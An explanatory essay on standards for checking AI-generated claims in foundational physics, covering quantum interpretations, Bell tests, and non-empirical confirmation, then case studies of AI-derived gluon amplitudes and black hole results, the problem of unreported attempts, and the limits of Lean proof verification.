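# Epistemic standards for verifying AI-generated claims in foundational physics

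## What a foundational claim is and what can check it

Foundational physics is the study of the basic laws of nature and what they imply about what exists. Its main subjects are quantum mechanics (the theory of atoms, light and subatomic particles), general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) and quantum gravity (the unfinished attempt to cover both with one theory). A foundational claim is a claim about those laws or the reality they describe. For example, the claim that the central equation of quantum mechanics needs an extra term is foundational, but a design for a better transistor is not, because it only applies quantum mechanics.

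Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce foundational claims. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text how to generate more. They can present a calculation, a proof or a whole candidate theory as a physics paper. A competent reader can check some of this output line by line. No available experiment can test other parts, so the reader needs another way to tell a discovery from persuasive speculation. Physicists and philosophers were debating how to do this long before LLMs existed, mostly in arguments about string theory and the meaning of quantum mechanics.

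About 300 physicists met in June 2025 to mark the centenary of quantum mechanics, and Quanta Magazine's report from the meeting, *‘It’s a Mess’* (2025), described the theory's meaning as still unsettled. The disagreement does not affect the theory's everyday use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory*, all parties share an operational core, a set of recipes for calculating the probabilities of experimental outcomes, but differ over what, if anything, to add to it.

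### Superposition and the measurement problem

The recipes start from the quantum state, a mathematical object that yields a probability for every outcome of every experiment on a system. Physicists often write it as a wave function. Suppose an electron can be in a state |0⟩, in which a certain measurement always gives the result 0, and in a state |1⟩, in which the same measurement always gives 1. Then the electron can also be in the state

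α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

where α and β are numbers whose squared sizes, |α|² and |β|², give the probabilities of the two results. This combination is a superposition, and experiments can tell it apart from ordinary ignorance. Fire electrons at a screen through two narrow slits, and alternating bands of many and few hits appear. If each electron had been in the "top slit" state or the "bottom slit" state, and the experimenter merely did not know which, the bands would be missing.

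Between measurements the state changes according to the Schrödinger equation. The equation is deterministic, so the state now fixes the state later. It is also linear: a superposition of two states evolves into the same superposition of whatever those two states would have become separately. Linearity causes the trouble. Take a measuring device in a ready state |R⟩, and assume it works properly:

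|0⟩|R⟩ → |0⟩|reads 0⟩ and |1⟩|R⟩ → |1⟩|reads 1⟩

Now let it measure the superposition. The equation leaves only one possible result:

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|R⟩ → α|0⟩|reads 0⟩ + β|1⟩|reads 1⟩

The device is now in a superposition of two readings, yet people who run such experiments report one reading each time. This is the measurement problem, the conflict between the smooth evolution of quantum states and the single definite outcomes people observe.

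Textbooks handle the measurement problem with the collapse postulate, which says that after a measurement, the state matching the result replaces the superposition. No standard version of the postulate specifies exactly what counts as a measurement. This hardly matters in the laboratory, because physicists can treat more and more of the apparatus as part of the quantum system until the predictions stop changing, but it matters to anyone who wants the theory to describe the apparatus too. The physicist John Bell argued that either the wave function is an incomplete description or the Schrödinger equation is not quite right, though some physicists reject both options.

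Their answers are usually called interpretations of quantum mechanics, accounts of what the formalism implies about reality. The Copenhagen interpretation is a loose label for the partly conflicting views of Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and their circle. On this interpretation, a measurement yields one outcome, the physicist changes the state to match, and there is no further process to describe. On epistemic views, such as QBism, the state represents someone's expectations, and a measurement revises them. Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie presented in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, adds particles that have definite positions at all times. The wave function guides these particles, and the device shows one reading because its particles are in one arrangement. Spontaneous collapse theories alter the Schrödinger equation so that superpositions break down at random. This hardly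 ever happens for a single particle, but it happens almost at once for anything as large as a pointer, so the pointer ends up in one place. On the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett III proposed in 1957, the last line of the derivation above is literally true. Both readings occur, each in its own branch of the world with its own copy of the experimenter.

*Interview with David Wallace* (2011) sorts interpretations of quantum mechanics by whether they change the physics or the philosophy. Bohm and the collapse theorists change the physics, while defenders of Copenhagen and of epistemic views change the philosophy by no longer reading the theory as a description of the world. On this scheme, anyone who changes neither is left with many-worlds, the view that Wallace, a philosopher of physics, himself defends. Critics reply that if every outcome happens, defenders of many-worlds must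 explain what it means to call one outcome more probable than another. Wallace treats that as a hard question about probability in general.

### Four kinds of claim

Papers in this field mix four kinds of claim, and a check that is decisive for one can be worthless for another.

A calculation within an accepted theory works out what known equations imply. Einstein's figure for the anomalous drift of Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, is an example. An algebraic error would make such a claim wrong, and a second derivation, a numerical evaluation or a special case with a known answer can expose it. An experiment tests the theory rather than the calculation. If astronomers had measured a drift of 50 arcseconds, that would have been evidence against general relativity, but the calculation would still have been correct.

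A mathematical theorem is a claim only that its conclusion follows from its premises. A gap in the proof or a counterexample defeats it, and a computer can check every step once someone has written the proof in a formal language such as Lean. In *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, Hontas Farmer (2026) contrasts mathematics, where a valid proof settles a question regardless of how the universe behaves, with physics, where a theory can only survive tests or fail them.

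A theorem with a valid proof can still mislead if its premises are unjustified. In 1932 John von Neumann published a theorem against hidden variables, extra facts beyond the quantum state that would fix the outcomes of measurements. Yet in 1952 Bohm published a working theory with such variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell’s Theorem* (2004) recounts that Bell traced the problem to an assumption about averages. In quantum mechanics the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages. Von Neumann required the same of the hypothetical states in which every quantity has a definite value, but Bell saw no physical reason to require it. A computer check of von Neumann's proof would have missed this problem because it would only test whether the conclusion followed from the assumptions.

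If a new theory makes its own predictions, it differs from its rivals about something an instrument could measure, so an observation can show it wrong. Timing affects how much a success counts. Astronomers had known about Mercury's drift for decades, so Einstein's figure was a postdiction, the derivation of a result already known. Farmer rates it as a very good one because Einstein adjusted nothing to make the number fit. General relativity also predicted, before anyone had measured it, that starlight passing near the Sun would bend by twice the Newtonian value. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues tested this during the eclipse of 1919.

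Some interpretations predict nothing new. Two theories are empirically equivalent when no possible observation could tell them apart, and physicists usually consider Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds empirically equivalent to standard quantum mechanics. *Bohmian Mechanics* (Tumulka, 2017) states that observers in a Bohmian universe see outcomes with exactly the usual quantum probabilities. Wallace concedes that nobody can test many-worlds against ordinary quantum mechanics, because in his view the two are the same theory. A contradiction or a failure to recover the standard probabilities could still rule out such an interpretation. So could a finding that superposition breaks down for large objects, which Wallace recommends testing, but that would count equally against ordinary quantum mechanics.

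Anyone who changes the equations of quantum mechanics has to use the new equations to rebuild everything physicists have since built on the old ones, including the quantum theory of light and the Standard Model of particle physics. Wallace regards this as the main drawback of changing the physics. A claim that two theories agree everywhere is also supported only as far as this rebuilding has succeeded.

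### Spontaneous collapse under test

Collapse theories belong with the new theories, though they often appear in lists of interpretations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse Theories* classes them as rivals to quantum mechanics that can in principle be tested against it. In the model that experimenters test most, continuous spontaneous localization (CSL), a random noise field drives the collapse. The noise also shakes charged particles, which makes them give off radiation that standard quantum mechanics does not predict.

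Several underground laboratories have looked for the radiation that collapse models predict. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) describes a search for X-rays between 1 and 140 kiloelectronvolts in a xenon detector built mainly to find dark matter. The search tightened the limits on CSL by a factor of 100 and those on the Diósi–Penrose model, which links collapse to gravity, by a factor of five. Angelo Bassi, a physicist at Trieste who works on these models, says that experiments more widely have so far limited the models' parameters but found no collapse signal. A signal might also identify the model, since *Atomic correlation effects in collapse-induced spontaneous radiation* (2026) finds that CSL and Diósi–Penrose predict different behaviour at low energies.

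How much the limits exclude depends on an assumption about the noise. The XENONnT limit is calculated for "white" noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies. It caps the ratio of the collapse rate to the square of the model's length scale at 3 × 10⁻³ per second per square metre. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) recalculates the cap for noise that fades above roughly 10¹² hertz and gets about 7 × 10¹¹, which is weaker by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) proposes a mechanism with no noise field and no radiation, which such searches cannot test, and suggests other tests with atom interferometers and vibrating mirrors. So experiments have excluded particular versions of the collapse idea, and its supporters can move to others. Each time, they have to state a new assumption,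 and anyone can ask how to test it.

### Bell's theorem: a philosophical dispute that became an experiment

In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen considered two particles that had interacted and then moved far apart. Quantum mechanics predicts that measurements on the two particles will be correlated. The three argued that, unless one particle can influence the other at a distance, each must have definite properties that the quantum state leaves out. For nearly thirty years the question looked like a matter of taste, because nobody disputed the predictions. In 1964 Bell proved that local hidden variables have consequences that differ from those of quantum mechanics, and in 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt turned his result into the CHSH inequality, which laboratories could test.

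A source sends one particle of each pair to each of two distant stations. At one station an experimenter chooses between two settings, a and a′, and records +1 or −1. At the other the choice is between b and b′, again with the result +1 or −1. Let E(a,b) stand for the average, over many pairs, of the product of the two results when the settings are a and b. The CHSH quantity is

S = E(a,b) + E(a,b′) + E(a′,b) − E(a′,b′)

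Suppose that each pair leaves the source with hidden variables that fix its result for every setting, and that the result at one station does not depend on the setting at the other. Write A, A′, B and B′ for the four results a given pair carries. The pair's contribution to S is then

A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are each +1 or −1, so they are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. Every pair therefore contributes +2 or −2, so the average must lie between −2 and 2. *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) presents this short argument. The longer proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not assume determinism, and shows that the bound is still 2 when the hidden variables fix only probabilities.

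Experimenters can use only one pair of settings on each pair of particles, so they estimate the four averages from four different samples. The argument therefore also assumes that these samples are alike, meaning that the hidden variables are not correlated with the choice of settings.

For a suitable pair of photons, quantum mechanics gives E = cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the polarizers at the two stations. With a at 0°, a′ at 45°, b at 22.5° and b′ at −22.5°, the polarizers are 22.5° apart in three of the four combinations, and each of these contributes cos 45°, about 0.707. In the fourth, a′ with b′, they are 67.5° apart, so E is cos 135°, about −0.707. This term is subtracted, which adds another 0.707 and brings the sum to 2√2, about 2.83. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum state can exceed this value.

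Stuart Freedman and Clauser ran the first test of a Bell inequality in 1972. After 200 hours of running time, their result violated the inequality by 6.5 standard deviations. A year later, Holt and Francis Pipkin ran a similar experiment and got a result that satisfied the inequality and missed the quantum prediction by nearly four standard deviations. Clauser then repeated their experiment with a different isotope of mercury, and his result agreed with the quantum prediction. He suggested that stress in the glass bulb holding their mercury had distorted the polarization readings. If Holt and Pipkin's experiment had been the only one, physicists might have believed for some years that the quantum prediction was wrong.

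Later experiments closed the remaining loopholes. A signal between the measuring stations might have coordinated the results, so in 1998 a group in Innsbruck placed the stations 400 metres apart, switched the settings too fast for a light-speed signal to pass between them, and measured S = 2.73 ± 0.02. Detectors that miss many photons might also have registered an unrepresentative sample. In 2015 three groups closed both loopholes at once. One ran only 245 trials, and its result exceeded the local limit by two standard deviations. Another reported that its data would have a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻³¹ if a local theory were true. Clauser, Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments of this type.

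The experiments ruled out every theory in which correlations between distant events have a local explanation, measurements have single outcomes and settings are independent of hidden variables. They did not rule out all hidden variables, as popular accounts often conclude. Bohm's theory has hidden variables and reproduces the results, but it is not local, because its particles respond instantly to distant ones. Many-worlds survives because it denies single outcomes, and collapse theories survive because they accept correlations that no common cause explains. Other theories let causes run backwards in time, or suppose that something in the past fixed both the settings and the results, a position known as superdeterminism. Shimony, Horne and Clauser objected to superdeterminism on grounds of method, arguing that a sceptic who allows hidden conspiracies of that kind can dismiss the result of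 any experiment.

Shimony called tests of Bell's inequality "experimental metaphysics". They ruled out the view of nature that Einstein had found most natural, but did not decide among the remaining interpretations of quantum mechanics. The tests were possible because a philosophical conviction had been stated precisely enough to yield a numerical prediction. Later theorists have used the same approach, for instance in the Local Friendliness theorem, which concerns observers who are themselves observed.

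### Standards for claims without data

No experiment yet favours string theory or loop quantum gravity, two elaborate mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity. Without such evidence, physicists rely on other standards. A theory should be consistent, with no contradictions and no probabilities that add up to more than one. It should recover known limits, so a theory of quantum gravity should reduce to general relativity for planets and to ordinary quantum mechanics where gravity is negligible. It should also be simple and have explanatory reach, meaning that it accounts for facts beyond those its inventors had in mind.

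Consistency and agreement with the known limits work well as filters, since a theory that fails either must be abandoned or at least repaired. Passing them proves much less because, as Farmer points out, a consistent theory can describe a universe other than ours. Simplicity is harder to apply. Supporters of many-worlds call it simple because it adds nothing to the Schrödinger equation, while opponents object to the number of worlds it posits.

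The philosopher Karl Popper set a stricter requirement in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934. He argued that no number of successes can prove a general law but one genuine failure can refute it, so a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it forbids something observers might see. An interpretation that predicts nothing new does not meet this requirement on its own. A theory of quantum gravity may meet it in principle even if no instrument can come close to making the decisive measurement. Popper's critics have long pointed out that experimenters always test a theory together with assumptions about the apparatus. When a result contradicts the prediction, they have to decide which to blame, as Clauser did when he blamed a glass bulb, apparently correctly.

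Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, defended a looser standard in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). He argued that theorists can have good reason to trust a theory before any test, and he gave three grounds. The first is that capable people have searched hard for an alternative and found none. The second is that earlier theories in the same tradition that also lacked alternatives later passed their tests, as the Standard Model did when the Higgs boson was found in 2012. The third is that the theory explains things it was not built to explain. With Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger, Dawid expressed the first ground in terms of probability. Nobody knows how many adequate alternatives exist, but a long, fruitless search makes it more likely that there are few, and the fewer there are, the more likely the theory is to be right. The reasoning is valid given its assumptions,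 but it does not establish how large the effect is, and a search that was never likely to find an alternative adds almost no support.

The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk answered in *Nature* in December 2014, mainly criticizing string theory and the multiverse. They argued that moving away from testing broke with centuries of scientific practice and endangered public trust in science. They noted that experiments had refuted beautiful theories before, including the steady-state model of the universe and SU(5), an early unified theory of the forces. They asked theorists to say what evidence would make them give up their theory. That question is easy to put to the author of any candidate theory, human or not. Dawid's grounds can justify spending a career on an idea, and physicists have always needed reasons of this kind to choose what to work on, but Ellis and Silk are right that such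 grounds don't justify calling the idea established.

### What fluent writing used to show

Readers of theoretical physics have also relied on an unwritten standard. Writing twenty pages of clear prose and heavy formalism took years of training, so such a paper was some evidence that its author knew the subject. An editor could reject most hopeless submissions at a glance and save careful reading for the rest.

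A convincing-looking paper is strong evidence of its author's competence only if competent authors are much more likely than others to produce one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 in 100 trained theorists could produce a convincing-looking paper on quantum gravity and that 2 in 100 untrained enthusiasts could. Seeing such a paper then multiplies the odds that its author is competent by 40. If an LLM raises the enthusiasts' figure to 60, the multiplier drops to about 1.3, and the reader can infer almost nothing about the author's competence from how the paper looks.

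The formal standards are also weaker for AI-generated claims. It takes an expert hours to find a contradiction deep in a paper that may have taken minutes to generate. Recovery of known limits is weaker evidence when the correct limits are common in an LLM's training text, because the system can steer a derivation towards them. An LLM can also easily assert explanatory reach that a theory lacks. Dawid's argument from missing alternatives depends on how many serious rivals a hard search turns up, and an LLM can write dozens. The argument weakens if any of them are sound, but someone has to read them all to find out.

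## Gluon amplitudes and black holes: calculations that can be checked exactly

A reader who can't judge a paper by its prose can still redo its calculation, ideally by a different method. This works best when physicists accept the underlying theory and the answer is a formula or a number. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca et al., February 2026) presents such a formula, which GPT-5.2 Pro proposed and another OpenAI model proved. Four of the five authors are academic physicists, but one of the four, Alexandru Lupsasca, also works for OpenAI, and the fifth, Kevin Weil, signed on the company's behalf.

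### A textbook zero and its exception

Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Physicists work out how likely a given gluon collision is from its scattering amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability. They calculate the amplitude by adding up Feynman diagrams, each representing one way the process could happen. "Tree" diagrams, which have no closed loops, give the first approximation. Each gluon has a helicity, which is plus if its spin points along its direction of motion and minus if it points the opposite way.

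The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, but their sum can sometimes be written very briefly. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found that the tree amplitude for exactly two minus gluons and any number of plus gluons reduces to a single term. Textbooks say the amplitude is zero when there is only one minus gluon, the "single-minus" case.

The textbook argument works by counting. Each of the n gluons has a polarization vector, which describes how its field is oriented. Every term in the amplitude multiplies each of these vectors by either another polarization vector or a momentum. The definition of the vectors leaves some freedom, and with a single minus gluon, physicists can use it to make the product of any two polarization vectors zero. A nonzero term would then have to multiply each of the n vectors by its own momentum factor. Tree diagrams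 contribute at most n − 2 momentum factors to each term, so every term is zero.

Physicists describe the momentum of a massless particle with two pairs of numbers, and the squared total momentum of gluons i and j is then a product of two brackets, ⟨ij⟩[ij]. The convenient choice of vectors involves dividing by ⟨1a⟩, where 1 is the minus gluon and a is any of the others, so the argument fails if ⟨1a⟩ is zero. In ordinary spacetime the two brackets always have the same size, so they vanish together. In Klein space, a mathematical setting with two dimensions of time and two of space, all the ⟨ij⟩ can be zero while the [ij] are not. Guevara and colleagues call this the half-collinear regime, and they believe that such amplitudes also exist for momenta with complex values.

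So the result does not change any predictions for particle colliders. Theorists study amplitudes in such settings because unexpectedly simple answers can point to a better formulation of the theory. Physicists already knew that the three-gluon amplitude was nonzero in this regime, and Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study said he had been curious about these processes since he came across them about fifteen years earlier.

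### From four worked cases to a general formula

The physicists derived a recursion relation that determines the amplitude for any number of gluons, then worked out the cases from three to six gluons by hand. The six-gluon expression has 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro reduced these expressions to much shorter ones, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. The short forms hold only in a region called R₁, where one gluon comes in and all the others go out.

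Let s(i,j) be +1 or −1, the sign of [ij], and let s(1, 2…m) be the sign of the same bracket for gluon 1 and the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Apart from standard factors, the proposed amplitude is the product, for m from 2 to n − 1, of

½ [s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2…m)]

Each factor is 1, 0 or −1, so the whole product is too.

The four-gluon case shows what the simplification involved. The physicists' version was

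½ [s(2,3) s(4,1) + s(1,2) s(3,4)]

and the model's version was

¼ [s(1,2) + s(2,3)] [s(3,4) + s(4,1)]

The two expressions disagree for four of the sixteen sign patterns. For example, if s(1,2) and s(4,1) are +1 and the other two are −1, the first expression gives −1 and the second gives 0. But in R₁ the signs give the order of four numbers, z₁ to z₄, one for each gluon. This pattern would require z₁ < z₂ < z₃ < z₄ < z₁, which is impossible. The other three patterns cannot occur in R₁ either, so the expressions agree there. Outside R₁ the example pattern can occur, and the short formula is then wrong.

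An internal version of GPT-5.2, with added software for long tasks, then worked on the problem for about 12 hours. OpenAI reports that the model arrived at the same formula and produced a proof. The recursion builds each amplitude from all the ways of splitting the list of gluons into consecutive blocks. In R₁, any block of two or more outgoing gluons contributes zero, so the only nonzero term comes from the split into single gluons. That term is a single product, which becomes the formula when written in terms of signs.

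### What each check could expose

The physicists checked the formula by hand against the Berends–Giele recursion, a 1988 method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones and is equivalent to summing all the Feynman diagrams. The check covers every number of gluons, so it would reveal whether a pattern guessed from four cases fails at, say, the seventh gluon. It would not reveal a mistake in how the physicists adapted the recursion to the half-collinear regime, where terms that are usually negligible matter, because the mistake would carry over into the formula.

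Another check takes the energy of one gluon to zero. In that limit, Weinberg's soft theorem requires the amplitude to become the amplitude for the remaining gluons multiplied by a known factor. For gluon n, that factor is ½ [s(n−1, n) + s(n,1)]. The last factor in the proposed product is ½ [s(n−1, n) + s(1, 2…n−1)]. Because the momenta add up to zero, s(1, 2…n−1) equals s(n,1), so the two factors match, and the rest of the product is the formula for n − 1 gluons. A lost factor of ½ or a wrong sign in this step would have broken the match. An error that multiplied every amplitude by the same constant would pass this check, but the three-gluon case, worked out by hand, rules it out.

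The remaining checks compare amplitudes in which the same gluons appear in a different order. Reversing the order must multiply the amplitude by (−1)ⁿ. When a photon-like particle, which gluons do not interact with, replaces one gluon, the U(1) decoupling identity requires the amplitudes for all its positions in the order to sum to zero. The Kleiss–Kuijf relations extend this to more complicated sums. A formula that was right for one order and wrong for another would fail these tests. Guevara and colleagues also list cyclicity, the rule that the starting point of the order does not matter, but they used that rule to extend their formula from R₁ to other regions, so it constrains the formula only in combination with the other checks.

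None of these checks requires trusting GPT-5.2. Later papers have built on the result. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) finds the same exception for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives the usual zero by another method and notes the half-collinear amplitudes as an exception.

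### How hard and how new

Jakub Krys studied amplitudes like these for four years as a doctoral student and used the textbook zero without questioning it. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, he judged it almost certain that the physicists had found the exception without AI. He credited GPT-5.2 Pro with helping to identify R₁ and rated the simplification as work at the level of a PhD student. The proof impressed him more. He put his own chance of producing it without strong help at under 5%, and doubted that most of his fellow students would have done better. But OpenAI did not release the transcripts, so he could not tell how much guidance the models had received.

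Krys also tested whether a model could have found the exception. He turned off web search and asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, about the textbook argument. He used three prompts with hints of different strength and ran each three or four times. The model found the flaw only when he told it that the argument failed for particular momenta and asked which kind of spacetime they belonged to. That hint reveals a lot, though Krys thought he had less than an even chance of matching the answer himself.

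The authors did publish a transcript for the graviton paper. They gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper, asked it to extend the result to gravity and mentioned two differences it should allow for. Most of their later prompts were short, such as "go ahead", though one told it which theorem to use. The paper appeared 15 days after the date on the transcript. Krys thought the work would have taken researchers at least weeks without AI.

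The models did work that few specialists could do quickly, on a question that physicists had already made precise. The physicists supplied the exception, a recursion that defined the right answer, and four worked examples. In a comment that OpenAI published with the result, Arkani-Hamed said he had long thought computers might take over the search for simple formulas. The formula was new, but its importance is not yet known. Guevara and colleagues say the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory remains to be understood.

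### Two results about black holes

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 10 November 2026, it advertised that the model had "solved two open problems in the physics of black holes" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic published a research account, *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026), a week later. One problem concerns the Hawking–Page transition and the other concerns the modular bootstrap.

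The Hawking–Page transition occurs in anti-de Sitter space, a model universe with constant negative curvature. Above a certain temperature, a black hole replaces a gas of particles as the most likely state. Under a conjecture called AdS/CFT, gravity in this space is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on its boundary. There the same transition appears as deconfinement, the release of particles similar to quarks and gluons. Physicists knew that the transition was abrupt when the boundary particles interact strongly, but it had been an open question since 2003 whether it was also abrupt when they interact weakly.

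The answer depends on one coefficient. Let u measure how deconfined the system is, with u = 0 for the confined phase. For small u, the system settles where

m²u² + bu⁴

is lowest, and m² falls through zero as the temperature rises. If b is positive, the lowest point moves smoothly away from u = 0. If b is negative, the curve bends down again at larger u before it finally turns up. There are then two valleys with a hill between them, and the system jumps from one to the other, much as water boils.

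*Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude calculated b = −1.481 × 10⁻³ λ², where λ is the strength of the interaction. The coefficient appears only in three-loop diagrams, which is why calculating it had taken so long. Its negative sign means that the transition is abrupt. The two valleys and the hill also match the three solutions on the gravity side: the gas, a large stable black hole and a small unstable one. This does not show that the transition persists at every strength between weak and strong.

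Several copies of Claude worked on separate parts of the calculation while another coordinated them. They compared results from different programs and methods, and reproduced exact solutions and published values for parts of the theory. Reproducing known values tests the code even if the model saw them in training, as long as the same code then produces the new number. One set of coefficients came from a single method, but the authors estimate that any error there is too small to change the sign of b, and the conclusion depends only on that sign. At the time of the report, the work was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

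The modular bootstrap derives limits from consistency alone. Take a suitable quantum theory on a surface shaped like a doughnut and add up exp(−βE) over all its energy levels E, where β sets the relative size of the surface's two circles. Swapping the circles changes β to 4π²/β but must leave the total the same. At β = 2π nothing changes, so the slope of the total must be zero there:

Σ E exp(−2πE) = 0

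The lowest level, the vacuum, has negative energy, so the theory must also contain levels with positive energy to balance it. A similar condition from the third derivative sets an upper limit on the energy of the first level above the vacuum. In the corresponding theory of gravity, this limits the mass of the lightest massive object. Finding the combination of conditions that gives the tightest bound may take a long search, but a reader can check a proposed combination without repeating it.

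### When both sides use the same model

The Russian report credits an internal Anthropic research model working on a task set by a physicist, while Anthropic credits Fable 5.2, so the two accounts may describe different runs. If so, agreement between the runs would be only a partial replication, because a Claude model would have done both calculations.

If two runs produced the same four digits, the match would probably not be a coincidence. It would make a dropped term or a programming slip unlikely, because such slips rarely lead to the same wrong number. It would be much weaker evidence against mistakes that come from the model's training, such as a convention reproduced incorrectly or a standard formula applied where it does not hold.

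Suppose, for illustration, that each run is wrong 10% of the time and that half of these errors come from a misunderstanding that every run shares. Two runs then agree on the wrong answer about 5% of the time and on the right answer about 85% of the time. When they agree, the chance of error is still between 5% and 6%, and further runs of the same model would not remove it. If all the errors were unrelated, agreement would reduce the chance of error almost to zero. A physicist who used Claude but tested the result on special cases worked out by other people would add real evidence, mostly from those cases. Models from different companies can also share mistakes, as a later case involving GPT-5 illustrates.

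### The missing denominator

Selective reporting, which means publishing successful attempts and leaving out failed ones, does not make a correct calculation wrong. The gluon formula would still solve its recursion even if OpenAI's models had failed to solve many other problems. But readers also want to know how often a model succeeds, and for that they need the number of attempts.

If Anthropic had started from 22 candidate problems (an invented figure) and published solutions to two, Claude's success rate would still be unclear. If Claude had worked on all 22, it would have succeeded 9% of the time. If Anthropic's staff had picked the two that looked most promising and Claude had tried only those, it would have succeeded every time. If the staff had already dropped other problems that went badly, the true rate would be below 9%. Two successes in 22 attempts would also be a small sample,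 compatible with success rates from about 1% to 29% even if the problems were typical of the field.

A physicist deciding whether to believe Claude's next result also needs to know what share of its claimed solutions turn out to be right. Two correct solutions would be an excellent record if Claude had claimed only two, but a reason to distrust it if it had claimed ten and experts had rejected the other eight.

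The number of attempts matters more when the checks are imperfect. Suppose each of 22 attempts had a 5% chance of producing a wrong answer that passed every check. The chance of at least one such answer would be 68%, and a reader who saw only the successes could not know there had been 22 attempts.

Anthropic has also disclosed failed attempts behind a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to number theory. It reports that 30 of the 60 agents (LLMs connected to tools such as code and search) tried to develop new ideas and could not, and Scientific American counts 650 ideas that did not work. These figures measure the search behind one result, but not how many problems Claude failed to solve. The result was a by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude did not do. Judged against that original goal, the work failed, though it could count as a success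 if the goal were set afterwards.

Fixing the problems in advance removes much of this doubt, which is one reason for benchmarks such as TheoPhysEval. A public challenge can do the same for a single problem. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a challenge that von Hippel, a former amplitudes researcher, set for AI companies. He wanted a very large computation because its difficulty is easier to judge beforehand than the difficulty of finding a new idea. About a month later, Claude had calculated a six-particle amplitude to nine loops in a simplified relative of the theory of gluons. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, reports in *Some HEP-TH News* that the run cost one to two thousand dollars and that Lance Dixon, a physicist with techniques for testing such results, validated the answer. Woit adds that Claude appears to have used known methods.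 Anthropic's staff had also begun by asking Claude which problem it was most likely to solve.

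## Yang–Mills theory and chiral fermions: what a verified proof says about nature

Lance Dixon could test the nine-loop amplitude because physicists know how such a quantity must behave in special cases. A long proof often has no comparable test, and one wrong step can invalidate it. Mathematicians increasingly rely on the proof checker Lean to check the steps. In autumn 2026, researchers used Lean to support AI-generated results about the theory of the nuclear forces, the particles that feel the weak force, and the limits of quantum computers.

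### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean user writes definitions, for example of a vector or a field, then a statement that uses them, and then a proof. Lean treats each statement as a type, roughly a category of objects, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel checks the proof by checking that the object has the right type, whether a person or an LLM wrote it. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on earlier mathematical results from OpenAI, described the verdict as binary, which removes the need to trust the model.

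Lean also lets users mark a gap with "sorry" or add their own axioms, so a reader should check that a finished proof has no gaps and uses only the standard axioms. Running the code is also worthwhile. On the Lean community's forum, Jon (2025) announced a complete proof of the Yang–Mills problem described below, including a figure of about 1.1 GeV for the mass it concerns. Another user, Eric Wieser, replied that Lean rejected the code because it referred to things that did not exist.

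The kernel cannot tell whether a statement is the one its author meant. Suppose a physicist wants to prove that a theory is stable, meaning that its energy V(H) has a fixed floor c for all configurations H of the field:

there is a c such that, for every H, c ≤ V(H)

Now suppose the physicist accidentally swaps the two halves:

for every H, there is a c such that c ≤ V(H)

The second version is true of every theory, stable or not, because c can be V(H) itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, even if the theorem were named "stability".

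Mistakes like this also occur in serious projects. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public library, warns that a two-dimensional toy model can satisfy its formal version of the Yang–Mills existence statement, because its definitions are not tied to Yang–Mills theory or to relativity. Until September 2026, one of its axioms was also contradictory. No theory could satisfy it, so any claim about "every such theory" would have been true simply because no such theory existed.

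### An error in a published paper

Formalizing a published paper, which means rewriting its argument in a language like Lean, can expose the same mistake. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, and a popular extension has two. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a widely cited test for whether the extended theory is stable. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) describes translating their paper. He had expected the work to be routine, but it showed that the paper's main theorem was false.

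The energy in this model depends on the overall size K of the fields and on a direction k:

V = K J₂(k) + K² J₄(k)

The 2006 test requires that, for every direction, J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. The energy then has a lower bound along each direction, which is −J₂²/(4J₄) where J₂ is negative. But the theory is stable only if a single lower bound holds for all directions.

In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². Along the directions with k₁ = cos θ and k₂ = −sin θ, the potential's minimum is about −100 at θ = 0.1 radians and about −10,000 at θ = 0.01, and it keeps falling as θ approaches zero. At θ = 0 both terms vanish, so the potential is bounded below in that direction too. The potential as a whole therefore has no lower bound, even though it has one in every direction.

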